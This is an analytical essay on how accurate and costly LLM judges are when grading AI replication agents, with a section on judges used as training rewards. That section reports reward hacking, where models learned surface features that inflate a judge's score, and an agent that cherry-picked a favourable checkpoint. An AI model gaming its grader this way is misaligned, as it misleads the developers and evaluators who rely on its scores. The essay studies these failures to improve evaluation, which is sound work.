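In *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), tools alone made little difference. The agents had worked on tasks in areas such as software engineering, finance and robotics, and test programs had established which of their runs succeeded. Of the 203 runs in the evaluation, 47 were successes and 156 were failures. Converted from percentages to counts, the judges' results were:

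| Judge | Passes given | Failed runs passed (of 156) | Successful runs failed (of 47) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 102 | 80 | 25 | 0.478 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 146 | 106 | 7 | 0.586 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 167 | 124 | 4 | 0.560 |
| Sonnet with a rubric for each task | 124 | 93 | 16 | 0.532 |
| Sonnet with tools | 143 | 105 | 9 | 0.568 |
| Sonnet with tools and a checking guide | 105 | 71 | 13 | 0.634 |

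Every judge passed more than twice as many runs as actually succeeded. Some of these wrong passes may be excusable, because a test program can check details that the written task leaves vague. Overall, the judges were still far too lenient. The best judge in the table was right 59% of the time, while a judge that failed every run without looking would have been right 77% of the time.

With tools, Sonnet wrongly passed 19 fewer runs but wrongly failed five more, so its balanced accuracy barely changed. Adding the checking guide to the tools helped more, because Sonnet then wrongly passed 34 fewer runs than with tools alone and wrongly failed four more. The guide's instructions are to plan what to inspect, record the findings, and pass a run only on positive evidence. An automated process had refined the guide using the judge's mistakes on other tasks.

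RECLAIM's auditor has both tools and strict instructions. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the instructions may matter as much as the tools. Salunkhe and colleagues already have a human score for each of their 396 runs, so they could test this by regrading the runs with either the tools or the strict instructions removed.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also found uneven results when it compared five agentic judges with three ordinary reasoning judges on benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two answers. On RM-Bench, the best agentic judge scored 84% and the other four scored between 50% and 67%, while the ordinary judges scored between 70% and 74%. On JudgeBench, two of the ordinary judges narrowly beat the best agentic one.

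The survey is only loosely relevant to replication. The judges used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The two answers also contain much of the evidence a judge needs. In a replication, the decisive evidence may be in a log or configuration file that a judge without tools never receives. Tools should help most there, if the judge looks in the right place and interprets what it finds correctly.

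### Repeating the grading

The simplest regrading experiment runs the same judge again on the same attempt. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to questions about software projects five times each. All five runs gave the same verdict on 99.2% of the 510 requirements, so the verdict varied on only about four.

Such consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that passed everything would be perfectly consistent. Repeating the grading and taking a majority vote removes only the errors that vary from run to run, not those that recur. For example, SimpleJudge doesn't receive an agent's Python code when it grades a Result Match leaf, so it will probably miss a hard-coded result every time.

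Most of Opus 4.5's errors seem to repeat from run to run. Its kappa was 0.98 between its own runs but 0.88 with human graders, the latter measured on a separate set of 200 verdicts from the same benchmark. Extra runs would therefore remove few of its disagreements with people, some of which may be the people's mistakes. Kappa between different judge models was lower, from 0.74 to 0.84 among Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep using one version of the judge and to compare agents only when that same version graded them.

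*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes an obvious mistake by a consistent judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never changed a grade when run at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. In a preliminary check, one criterion required a response to a medical question not to ask the user for more information. Haiku wrote, correctly, that the response did ask and therefore failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent judge in the study, gave the same wrong verdict.

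The judge in MBABench-2.0 was less consistent but may be easier to improve. Poeltl and colleagues had it grade each of 90 attempts three times, and all three runs agreed on 90.0% of the criteria. On each of the other criteria, one of the three verdicts differed from the other two, so these minority verdicts make up 3.3% of the total. The judge's error rate against experts was 3.6%. If the majority is usually right, nearly all of the judge's errors vary from run to run, and a majority vote would remove most of them. This comparison is rough because the experts graded only 12 attempts.

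To test the judge on cases with known answers, the team took correct workbooks and made two versions for each criterion, one that satisfied it and one that deliberately violated it. Single verdicts were right 98.2% of the time, and the majority of three verdicts was right on 217 of the 218 workbooks. The judge did worse on real attempts, missing 11.1% of the violations that experts found in agents' work, compared with 3.4% of the planted ones.

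An agentic judge may vary more from run to run because it chooses what to inspect, and two runs may open different parts of a workbook. Repeatability is therefore worth measuring for judges like RECLAIM's auditor, where a one-point change in the score can reverse the verdict. In the study by Falck and colleagues, the judge's rankings of replication attempts also varied between runs, agreeing with a tau of only 0.66.

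### Rewording the rubric

When several judges disagree, the rubric may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether rewriting the rubric to reduce disagreement also brings the judges' scores closer to human ratings. They used three datasets that people had already rated: news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogue. The five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

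An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, first split each rubric for the summaries and dialogues into separate clauses. The medical rubrics already came in separate parts. The judges graded a sample of items clause by clause, which showed where they disagreed most. The editor then rewrote the most disputed clauses, using the judges' reasons and, where possible, examples of clear passes and fails. It received no human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric in the same way.

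On the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.58 to 0.65. With the control, agreement was 0.57, so the choice of which clauses to rewrite mattered. But the judges' agreement with the human experts (Kendall's tau) changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, which rules out all but a very small improvement.

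On all three datasets, the judges also agreed slightly less with people after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the random ones, though each difference could be due to chance. On the medical conversations and the dialogues, the procedure did not clearly change either kind of agreement.

Disagreement among judges can show that a clause is ambiguous without showing which reading the human graders had in mind. The editor has to pick one, and if it picks the wrong one, the judges will agree on something the experts didn't mean. The editor was a Claude model, like three of the judges, so it may have chosen wording that those judges interpret alike. The three Claude judges already agreed with each other more than the three small judges from different developers did, although the two groups also differed in model size.

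The same could happen with RECLAIM's target of "negligible bias". Suppose an editor model rewrites it as "bias below 0.01". Every judge can apply that rule, so their verdicts will probably match. But if the original experiment was only precise enough to detect a bias of 0.05, the judges will also agree in failing good replications. Han and Kim recommend using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then deciding what those clauses should mean from a small set of human labels or the original instructions. For a replication, the paper's author could decide.

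## Judges used to train the agents they grade

Developers can also use a judge to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts at a task, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Falck and colleagues trained a replication agent called Faraday this way. A judge that grades accurately at first can still be a poor source of reward, because training changes the submissions it has to grade.

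### How training turns a rare error into a common one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 100 attempts before training. The judge passes 20 real successes and one failure that looks like a success. Training makes both kinds of passed attempt more likely, and if the misleading kind is easier to produce, it spreads faster:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes, passed | 20 | 30 |
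| Misleading failures, passed | 1 | 30 |
| Other failures, failed | 79 | 40 |
| Score given by the judge | 21% | 60% |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The judge grades each kind of attempt exactly as it did before, and only the mix of attempts has changed. It would have looked excellent in a validation on the first 100 attempts.

Some judge errors make a measurement wrong but don't harm training. Falck and colleagues used a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the program compares each score with the others. If a judge scores every attempt ten points too high, the published score is wrong but the comparisons don't change. Random errors slow training down but tend to cancel out over many attempts. The main danger is a judge that consistently favors something other than quality.

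Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced errors of this kind. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow instructions or answer medical questions, and added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen surface feature, such as a certain format. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run. On the medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with the most damaging bonus.

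The model tended to discover a feature sooner if good answers already had it more often than bad ones. This makes flaws in a judge harder to detect, because a judge that relies on such a feature will usually be right about ordinary submissions. For example, careful write-ups probably accompany good experiments more often than bad ones. A judge that gave too much weight to the write-up could therefore agree with experts until training led the agent to write up bad experiments carefully.

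The same thing can happen without a planted error. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used in training, graded the same answers. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, though Sonnet may also have become less accurate as the answers changed.

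These experiments used written answers, and a judge that can inspect code and logs may be harder to mislead. The results still show why agreement measured before training is not enough to validate a judge.

### Replica's tasks and rubrics

Falck and colleagues built Replica, a set of 310 tasks, from 100 papers. For each task, an automated pipeline removes one figure from a paper and keeps its caption. The agent gets one hour and part of a GPU to run the experiment and submit a new figure with a write-up. It is not allowed to look up the original paper or code written for it. It may shrink an experiment that wouldn't fit the budget, as long as it reports the change. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, while the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to fields such as materials science and weather forecasting.

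Each task has its own automatically generated rubric. The printed examples cover the figure's appearance, the paper's claim, the implementation and the experimental effort, and describe low-scoring and high-scoring work for each. The judge also scores scientific integrity, which serves a similar purpose to RECLAIM's integrity flags.

One task comes from a paper on boosting, a method that combines many simple classifiers. The missing figure should have ten panels with nearly identical U-shaped curves. An attempt earns full marks for the claim if all ten curves are clearly U-shaped, and about half if the shape is faint. It earns none if the curves are flat and the agent doesn't acknowledge that this contradicts the paper.

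Another rubric, for a figure about timing in an older type of neural network, seems to rely partly on guesswork. It describes the vertical axis as "plausibly logarithmic", and the two curves it calls for are inferred from a different figure. If the original figure has only one curve, an accurate copy would lose marks, and training would teach the agent to add a second.

The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It runs in the same container as the agent it grades, so it can inspect the code, the saved versions, the figure and the write-up. It also reviews that agent's actions turn by turn.

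### Noise and agreement with experts

Noise in the judge's scores matters in GRPO because eight attempts by one agent at one task may be close in quality, so small random errors can reorder them. Falck and colleagues took 16 groups of eight attempts from late in training, had the judge score each attempt eight times, and calculated how much of the variation within each group came from the judge instead of the attempts. They repeated this with a baseline judge, which used the same model but one general prompt for every task. Averaging three scores from the rubric judge reduced the noise as much as averaging eight from the baseline.

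The evidence that the rubrics also made the judge more accurate is weaker. In the expert rankings described earlier, the rubric judge agreed with experts only slightly more than the baseline judge did (a Kendall's tau of 0.19 against 0.15). When the two judges disagreed about which of two attempts should rank higher, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

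In each ranking, the experts compared four attempts from different stages of Faraday's training and two from Claude and Codex. Falck and colleagues report only the overall figures. Separating the results by training stage would show whether the experts also saw an improvement, and whether they agreed with the judge less as training went on.

### Training Faraday

Faraday is based on Qwen3.6-27B. It plans the research and gives the programming to a coding agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 mini for the first 382 training steps and on GPT-5.5 after that. At each of about 659 steps, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, for a total of about 53,000 attempts, or roughly 220 per training task.

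For most of the training, the reward was a single score from the judge. From step 491, it was the average of three scores, and the judge also assigned credit to each turn. In a test without this division of credit, the reward collapsed after about 50 steps. Dividing credit made training more stable, but it also gave the judge more influence, because its mistakes about which turns mattered also affect what the agent learns.

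Falck and colleagues then compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, giving each agent eight attempts per task. Faraday had a higher average score than both other agents on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the held-out tasks (about 41 of 68). If the three agents were equally good, each would come first about a third of the time. Before training, Faraday's underlying model had done worse than all three agents in the same setup.

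The judge that graded this comparison was also used to train Faraday. Results on held-out tasks show that what Faraday learned carries over to new papers, but they don't show whether it learned research skills or habits that only raise this judge's scores, because either could carry over equally well.

GPT-5.5 was the judge, one of the competitors and Faraday's coding tool. A preference for its own code can't easily explain the whole result, because Codex would have benefited too, yet it scored lower than Claude. The greater concern is that only Faraday had learned from this judge's scores.

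### The independent evidence for Faraday

In a second human study, 11 experts ranked attempts by Faraday, Claude and Codex without knowing which agent had made each one. They preferred Faraday to Claude in 80% of the 41 rankings, to Codex in 88%, and to both in 71%.

This is evidence in Faraday's favor, but the researchers included only sets in which the judge scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both competitors on a scale from 0 to 1. The study therefore shows that most of Faraday's clearest wins hold up. It can't show how often the judge overlooked a better attempt by Claude or Codex, or which agent would win the close cases. Falck and colleagues say it doesn't establish an average preference for Faraday.

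The researchers also read some of the attempts and found good reasons for Faraday's lead. In one task, after training failed, the coding agent tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. On the same task, Codex steered its network towards the expected behavior and picked a favorable checkpoint. But the researchers again looked at the attempts where the judge gave Faraday its largest leads. Random attempts, or ones that Faraday lost, would have been a harder test.

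Four Faraday replications each received comments from the original paper's authors. One author thought the implementation followed an equation in the paper more closely, and another comment was that the chosen problem was "probably too easy". The authors weren't comparing Faraday with the other agents, so their comments don't help settle which agent is best.

### Whether Faraday exploited the judge

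Falck and colleagues do not report a systematic search for reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the work it is supposed to measure), or tracking a second judge during training. Faraday scored about the same as Claude on scientific integrity, but that score came from the judge whose reliability is in question. They did observe Faraday working more rigorously than its competitors. In their announcement, they say they are still investigating whether this kind of training reduces reward hacking.

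Another of their experiments offers weak evidence that the judge has no simple loophole. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the Codex agent's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback on previous attempts, and the scores hardly improved. If a prompt could describe an easy way to get high scores from the judge, this process might have found it. But Opus had fewer than 2,000 attempts to learn from, far fewer than Faraday, and training can also instill habits that are hard to put into words.

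Falck and colleagues argue that a judge that reviews a whole attempt afterwards is a "moving target", and so harder to exploit than a test fixed in advance. But Yang and colleagues argue that if a rubric's criteria stay the same, a shortcut that works once will earn a reward every time. Replica's rubrics are specific to each figure, which should make a shortcut found on one figure less useful on others. However, Faraday attempted each training task more than 200 times, so a shortcut that worked on only one task could still be rewarded repeatedly.

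Yang and colleagues tried to make their target less predictable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. With the full rubric, Sonnet's score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping about 30% of the criteria reduced the decline to 18.0 points, and dropping about half reduced it to 16.4.

### What a sufficient validation would need

Experts need to grade new submissions from the trained agent, because JudgeEval doesn't test whether a judge's grades stay accurate once an agent has trained on them. Starace and colleagues used it to test whether o3-mini could stand in for a human when grading replications.

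The labels must also be separate from any used to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted it until it matched human labels on 80% of a 15-item subset. On the full set of 54 code repositories, the same prompt matched 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, the judge matched the human labels on about 16 of the other 39 (41%).

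The simplest study of Faraday would have experts blindly compare its attempts with Claude's, chosen at random from the held-out tasks. If experts truly preferred Faraday 65% of the time, about 85 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Falck and colleagues could also use the comparisons to test whether the judge agrees with experts as often on Faraday's work as on Claude's.

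A second judge that played no part in training can check far more attempts. Three agents making eight attempts at each of 68 held-out tasks produce 1,632 attempts, which could be regraded without new experiments. Both judges could also grade attempts from regular points in training to show whether their scores start to diverge. The second judge should preferably come from another developer, since related models may share weaknesses.

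In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A frozen copy of the starting model supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the second judge. After about step 120, the training judge's scores kept rising but Claude's began to diverge, so the researchers used the model from step 100. Then 25 machine learning experts compared its plans with the starting model's on 100 research goals, with three experts per goal, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of the comparisons.

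The second judge, Claude, also identified a fault that the training judge missed. As training continued, the training judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less and less efficient. The experts' verdict was closer to Claude's. They found the trained model's plan more feasible only 36.4% of the time.

A second judge can't replace the experts. When Goel and colleagues had three leading models compare plans, the models' majority verdict matched the experts' verdict with a kappa of only 0.297. A second judge also loses some of its independence once researchers use it to decide when to stop training, because they are then selecting a model for the high scores that judge gives it.

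Faraday could also be tested on a benchmark with different rubrics and a different judge. Falck and colleagues suggest PaperBench as a possible benchmark for a more general agent trained on a wider range of tasks. PaperBench's standard judge is another OpenAI model, but an author of each replicated paper helped write its rubric, and Faraday has never trained on that judge's scores.

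## What grading costs and what cheaper grading loses

Experts are too expensive to grade every attempt, but some language models are expensive judges too. Starace and colleagues estimated in 2025 what each grader would cost per submission. The last column multiplies their estimates by the 646 runs in their experiments:

| Grader | Cost per submission | Cost for 646 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | $5,000 |
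| o3-mini | $66 | $43,000 |
| o1-mini | $72 | $47,000 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | $78,000 |
| o1 | $830 | $536,000 |
| Human expert | $1,200 | $775,000 |

The human figure assumes 12 hours of work at a hypothetical $100 an hour and is probably too low. Twelve hours leaves less than two minutes for each leaf of an average rubric, and the "tens of hours" that Starace and colleagues mention elsewhere in their paper would cost at least $2,000 at the same rate. This hardly affects the case for o3-mini, because a person costs 18 times as much on the low estimate and 30 times as much at $2,000. The estimate matters more for o1, which saves only $370 per submission if an expert needs 12 hours.

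### Why one submission costs so much

SimpleJudge uses 50 million input tokens per submission because it resends the paper and the selected files in the call for each leaf. Sending a 25,000-token paper 416 times, once per leaf, would use over 10 million input tokens, not counting any code. SimpleJudge also writes about 2 million output tokens per submission.

A newer judge isn't necessarily cheaper. Salunkhe and colleagues price Claude Sonnet 5, RECLAIM's auditor, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Grading one PaperBench submission at those rates would cost $100 for input and $20 for output, nearly twice o3-mini's bill in 2025. They also list 2026 prices for the four models they tested as agents, and three of those would cost far less:

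| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | One submission | With 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $7.56 | $1.39 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.20 | $17.40 | $6.60 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $0.45 | – | $2.70 | $27.90 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | $71.00 | $21.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | – | $10.00 | $120.00 | – |

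These bills are calculated as if every model used as many tokens as SimpleJudge did in 2025. Real bills would differ, because models split text into tokens differently and some reason at greater length.

The cached price applies when a prompt begins with the same text as one the provider has recently processed. SimpleJudge suits caching fairly well, because its prompt puts the paper and the files before the requirement. If the whole submission fits in the context window, hundreds of calls can share almost their entire prompt. With a longer submission, the judge selects and orders the files anew for each leaf, so the shared text ends after the paper and its authors' clarifications. The 90% in the table is therefore a favorable case. Caching is still the first saving to try, because the prompt stays the same and the grades shouldn't change.

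Switching to a cheaper model changes the grades, and nobody seems to have published JudgeEval scores for the models in this table. Some evidence from mathematics is encouraging. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested cheap judges on 435 proofs that language models had written and experts had graded. Every judge had a kappa between 0.61 and 0.73. Failing every proof unread would have matched the experts 78% of the time, but with a kappa of zero. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the judges, passed slightly fewer proofs than the experts did. But a proof fits into one prompt, while a replication judge has to find its evidence among many files, so a cheap model would need to be tested on JudgeEval before grading replications.

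### Grading only the code

PaperBench Code-Dev, which keeps only the Code Development leaves, cuts the cost of grading with o3-mini from $66 to about $10. Those leaves make up 44% of all leaves, so dropping the others can't explain the whole saving. The remaining calls must also be shorter or cheaper, perhaps partly because they leave out the execution log.

The correlation between o1's scores on the two benchmarks is weak, at 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for only about 23% of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues fitted a line that puts the full score at about 0.45 times the Code-Dev score, plus 5 points. For o1's average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, the line predicts a full score of 24.5%, close to the measured 24.4%, but it would predict the score on any one paper poorly.

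Some of that scatter may come from the agent rather than the cheaper grading. Starace and colleagues don't say whether the two scores came from the same attempts, and separate attempts can get very different scores. On the paper about training neural networks to solve physics equations, o1's three full attempts scored 21%, 0% and 29%. Grading the same submissions both ways would show how much information the cheaper grading loses.

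Code-Dev loses all evidence that the code works, so an agent that improved only at getting its experiments to run would not score higher on it.

### Pruning the rubric

Starace and colleagues also tried cutting the rubric tree off at a fixed depth. They joined all the requirements below that depth in each branch into one long requirement, which the judge scored between 0 and 1 instead of marking each leaf. Cutting at depth 3 reduced the cost tenfold, to roughly $7 at o3-mini's average price, and the Replication Score stayed close to the one from the full rubric.

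They show this for only one submission, the attempt at RICE, graded three times at each depth. They call the method experimental and report unsatisfactory results in other cases, without saying how many. A similar total is weak evidence that the judge graded the branches correctly, because generous scores on some can cancel harsh scores on others.

Pruning makes each grading mistake move the score more. If RICE's 361 leaves had equal weight, one wrong verdict would move the score by 0.3 points. With 36 equally weighted branches, a branch score that was off by half of the branch's full credit would move it by 1.4 points. Pruning also makes the results harder to validate, because the judge no longer gives verdicts on single leaves that can be compared with a human's pass-or-fail labels.

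A less drastic option would be to grade ten leaves per call but still ask for a separate verdict on each. Input would fall to about 5 million tokens while output stayed at 2 million, so at Sonnet 5's prices the bill would drop from $120 to $30. Each verdict could still be compared with a human label. The judge might attend less closely to each leaf, or one verdict might influence the next, but a run on JudgeEval could measure these effects.

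### One audit for the whole attempt

RECLAIM replaces the hundreds of calls with a single audit of up to 25 rounds. Salunkhe and colleagues don't report how many tokens an audit uses, so its cost can only be estimated roughly. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10,000-token prompt, and each round adds 8,000 tokens of files and command output. Every round resends the whole conversation, so 15 rounds would use about 990,000 input tokens. With 600 output tokens per round, that audit would cost about $2. Using all 25 rounds would cost about $5, and caching would reduce both figures.

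Cheaper grading gives less detail. PaperBench can show that an agent implemented the right method but never ran the comparisons with other methods, while RECLAIM's score covers one result from the paper. Finding out why runs failed took a second reading by a language model. Pass-or-fail verdicts also make comparisons between agents noisy. If an agent reproduces 18% of 100 papers, its score has a standard error of almost four percentage points, and the researchers decline to rank agents with similar results.

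### Grading compared with the attempt itself

Whether a judge is expensive depends partly on the cost of the attempt it grades. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost $400 in API credits. They expected a Code-Dev attempt to take half the time and so cost about $200. RECLAIM's runs cost an average of $12.21, excluding the audit, and GPU time made up 78% of that.

| Setup | Attempt | Grading | Grading's share of the total |
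|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, o3-mini as judge | $400 | $66 | 14% |
| PaperBench, o1 as judge | $400 | $830 | 67% |
| PaperBench, expert for 12 hours | $400 | $1,200 | 75% |
| PaperBench Code-Dev, o3-mini as judge | $200 | $10 | 5% |
| RECLAIM, estimated audit | $12.21 | $2–5 | 14–29% |

As attempts get cheaper, leaf-by-leaf grading becomes harder to justify. At Sonnet 5's prices, SimpleJudge would cost ten times as much as the average RECLAIM run.

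For estimating an agent's average score, a second attempt is often a better use of money than a better judge. One attempt by o1, graded by o1, costs $1,230, while two attempts graded by o3-mini cost $932. Since attempts by the same agent at the same paper can differ by almost 30 points, a second attempt will usually make the estimate more accurate than o1's slightly better grading would. However, it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too lenient, and measuring that leniency requires human labels.

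### How many expert labels to buy

A common approach is to have the judge grade every attempt and experts grade a random share, then use the differences to correct the judge's average. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how large that share should be:

share = √[(judge's cost ÷ expert's cost) × d ÷ (v − d)]

Here d is the average squared difference between the judge's grade and the expert's, and v is the variance of the experts' grades. With pass-or-fail verdicts, d is the rate of disagreement, and v is the share of passes times the share of fails. Experts should grade more when the judge is inaccurate and less when their time is expensive.

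RECLAIM can serve as an example, with some assumptions. If the human graders passed 73 of the 396 runs, as in the earlier example, they disagreed with the auditor on about 26, so d is 0.066 and v is 0.150. Suppose also that an audit costs $2 and an expert spends half an hour on a run, at $50. The best share is √(0.04 × 0.066 ÷ 0.084), or about 18%. A budget of $4,000 would then buy:

| Method | Runs graded | Expert labels | Standard error of the success rate |
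|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 80 | 80 | 4.3 points |
| Auditor on every run, experts on 18% | 370 | 65 | 3.5 points |

Experts alone would need about $6,100 to match the second result, so the auditor saves roughly a third.

That calculation treats the runs as free. If each run also costs $12.21, the saving shrinks to about 10% and the best share rises to 47%, because it makes sense to learn more from a run once someone has paid for it.

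The auditor also has to be quite accurate to be worth using. With these costs, Angelopoulos and colleagues' method has experts grade every run once the disagreement rate passes 14%. An auditor that was right 85% of the time would therefore not be worth even $2, because failing every run without reading it would be right 82% of the time. If the runs were free, an auditor that cost three times as much but made half as many errors would give the same precision for 9% less money.

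### Which attempts experts should check

Experts can check some runs more often than others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the chance of an expert check should rise with the square root of the judge's expected squared error, and that experts should check every item above a certain level of uncertainty. If the judge is wrong on roughly 25% of runs with a score of 7 or 8 and roughly 1% of runs with a score of 2, experts should check the first group five times as often. Every run still needs some chance of a check, or the correction would miss mistakes the judge makes confidently. The method also needs a good estimate of where the judge is unreliable, which is hard to get before experts have labeled any runs.

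The money could instead pay for repeated judge calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives more calls to the items on which a judge's scores vary most, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices. If two judges would give the same scores on average, one that costs 12 times as much is worth using only if its scores have less than a twelfth of the variance. Both methods reduce only random variation, so they would do little to improve the grades from a judge like the one Raghavendra and colleagues tested, whose mistakes mostly seem to recur.

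Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give an example of buying too few labels. They compared five chatbot setups on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5 in place of human experts to provide the labels, at 16 times the judge's price. When they labeled 5% of the prompts, the small number of labels caused about 90% of the variance in their estimates, but labeling took only about 14% of the spending. If each part of the variance is inversely proportional to the spending on it, the best split makes the labels' share of the variance equal to their share of the spending. By that rule, they should have bought several times as many labels for each judge score.

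Landesberg and Narayan also recommend 50 to 200 labels for each system under test, to check whether a correction measured on one system works for another. At $50 a label, that would cost $10,000 to $40,000 for RECLAIM's four agents, while all 396 runs cost $4,835. Few benchmark builders will pay that much, which may be why separate error rates for each agent are rare.

PaperBench's labels are cheaper per item, but how much information they give depends on how they are spread across submissions. JudgeEval includes a grade for every leaf of each submission. If a judge's errors on leaves from the same submission have a correlation of 0.05, 400 labels from one submission give as much information about the judge's accuracy as 19 independent labels, while 20 labels from each of 20 submissions give as much as about 205. The second plan takes longer because the experts have to get to know 20 submissions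 instead of one. If that takes two hours per submission and grading takes two minutes per leaf, the second plan takes 53 hours instead of 15. It therefore costs three and a half times as much and gives almost 11 times the information.

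## How judge errors change the headline score

A headline score averages the judge's verdicts, so anyone who knew how often the judge errs in each direction could work out how far the score is from the truth. PaperBench and RECLAIM do not publish both error rates, but their other figures limit what the true scores could be.

### From error rates to a score

A judge passes an item either because the item deserves it and the judge recognizes that, or because the item deserves to fail and the judge misses the fault. Adding the two cases gives:

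observed score = recall × true score + false-positive rate × (1 − true score)

Reasonable starting values are o3-mini's results on JudgeEval, where its accuracy, precision and recall were all 0.83. If precision and recall were calculated for passes only, about half the leaves deserved to pass and the false-positive rate was about 0.17. An agent that satisfies 5% of a rubric would then score 0.83 × 0.05 + 0.17 × 0.95 ≈ 20%, and about four-fifths of that score would come from leaves the judge wrongly passed.

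| True score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 100% | 83% |

Each extra point of true score adds 0.66 points (recall minus the false-positive rate) to the observed score, so a ten-point gap between two agents shrinks to 6.6 points. The 0.66 stays the same if JudgeEval's figures average over passes and fails, as they probably do, but the false-positive rate could then be well above or below 0.17.

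Whether the judge inflates or deflates a score depends on the true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true score equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate (one minus recall). Here that point is 50%. For the lenient judge in the first worked example, with a miss rate of 0.10 and a false-positive rate of 0.23, it is 70%, which is why that judge gave the strongest of the three submissions exactly the right number of passes. Replication agents mostly score far below 50%, so a judge that awards the right number of passes on a test set where half the items truly pass will tend to be too generous to them, if its error rates stay the same.

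### Weighted rubrics and shared errors

In PaperBench, a leaf's weight in the total score is the product of its shares at every level of the tree. The error in a Replication Score is the total weight of wrongly passed leaves minus that of wrongly failed ones. The formula above still works with weights in place of counts, provided the judge is no more likely to err on heavy leaves than on light ones.

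Uneven weights make chance errors matter more. Suppose a rubric's root has four equally weighted branches. Three contain 100 equally weighted leaves each, and the fourth is a single leaf worth 25% of the score. Although the rubric has 301 leaves, chance errors average out only about as well as they would over 16 equally weighted leaves.

Shared errors are a bigger problem. If a judge gets 17% of 400 equal leaves wrong and the mistakes are independent, the score will typically land within about 1.9 points of the value the formula predicts. If mistakes on the same submission have a correlation of 0.05, the typical deviation grows to 8.6 points. A single misread file or exaggerated claim in a README could cause such a correlation. Expanding the rubric to 4,000 leaves would only reduce the deviation to 8.4 points.

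### Why JudgeEval's error rates do not fit PaperBench's agents

With a false-positive rate of 17%, even an agent that satisfied nothing would score 17% on average. Five of the six agents in the main experiment by Starace and colleagues scored less than that. Solving the formula for the true score, with a recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.17, gives impossible results for all five:

| Agent | Published score | Implied true score |
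|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 6% |
| o1 | 13.2% | −6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | −17% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | −20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | −21% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | −22% |

Automatic zeros explain part of this. A submission without a reproduce.sh script gets zero on every Execution and Result Match leaf, so the judge cannot pass those leaves by mistake. Ten runs that used forbidden resources also got zero, though none were o3-mini's.

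A missing script does not affect Code Development leaves, and the agents based on o3-mini and Gemini scored only 5.1% and 5.0% on those. Even if every pass were a mistake, the judge's false-positive rate on their code could hardly exceed 5%. One of o3-mini's attempts at the paper on forgotten examples scored 0.1% overall, whereas a judge with a 17% false-positive rate would have wrongly passed almost 150 of the 872 Code Development leaves in that paper's rubric.

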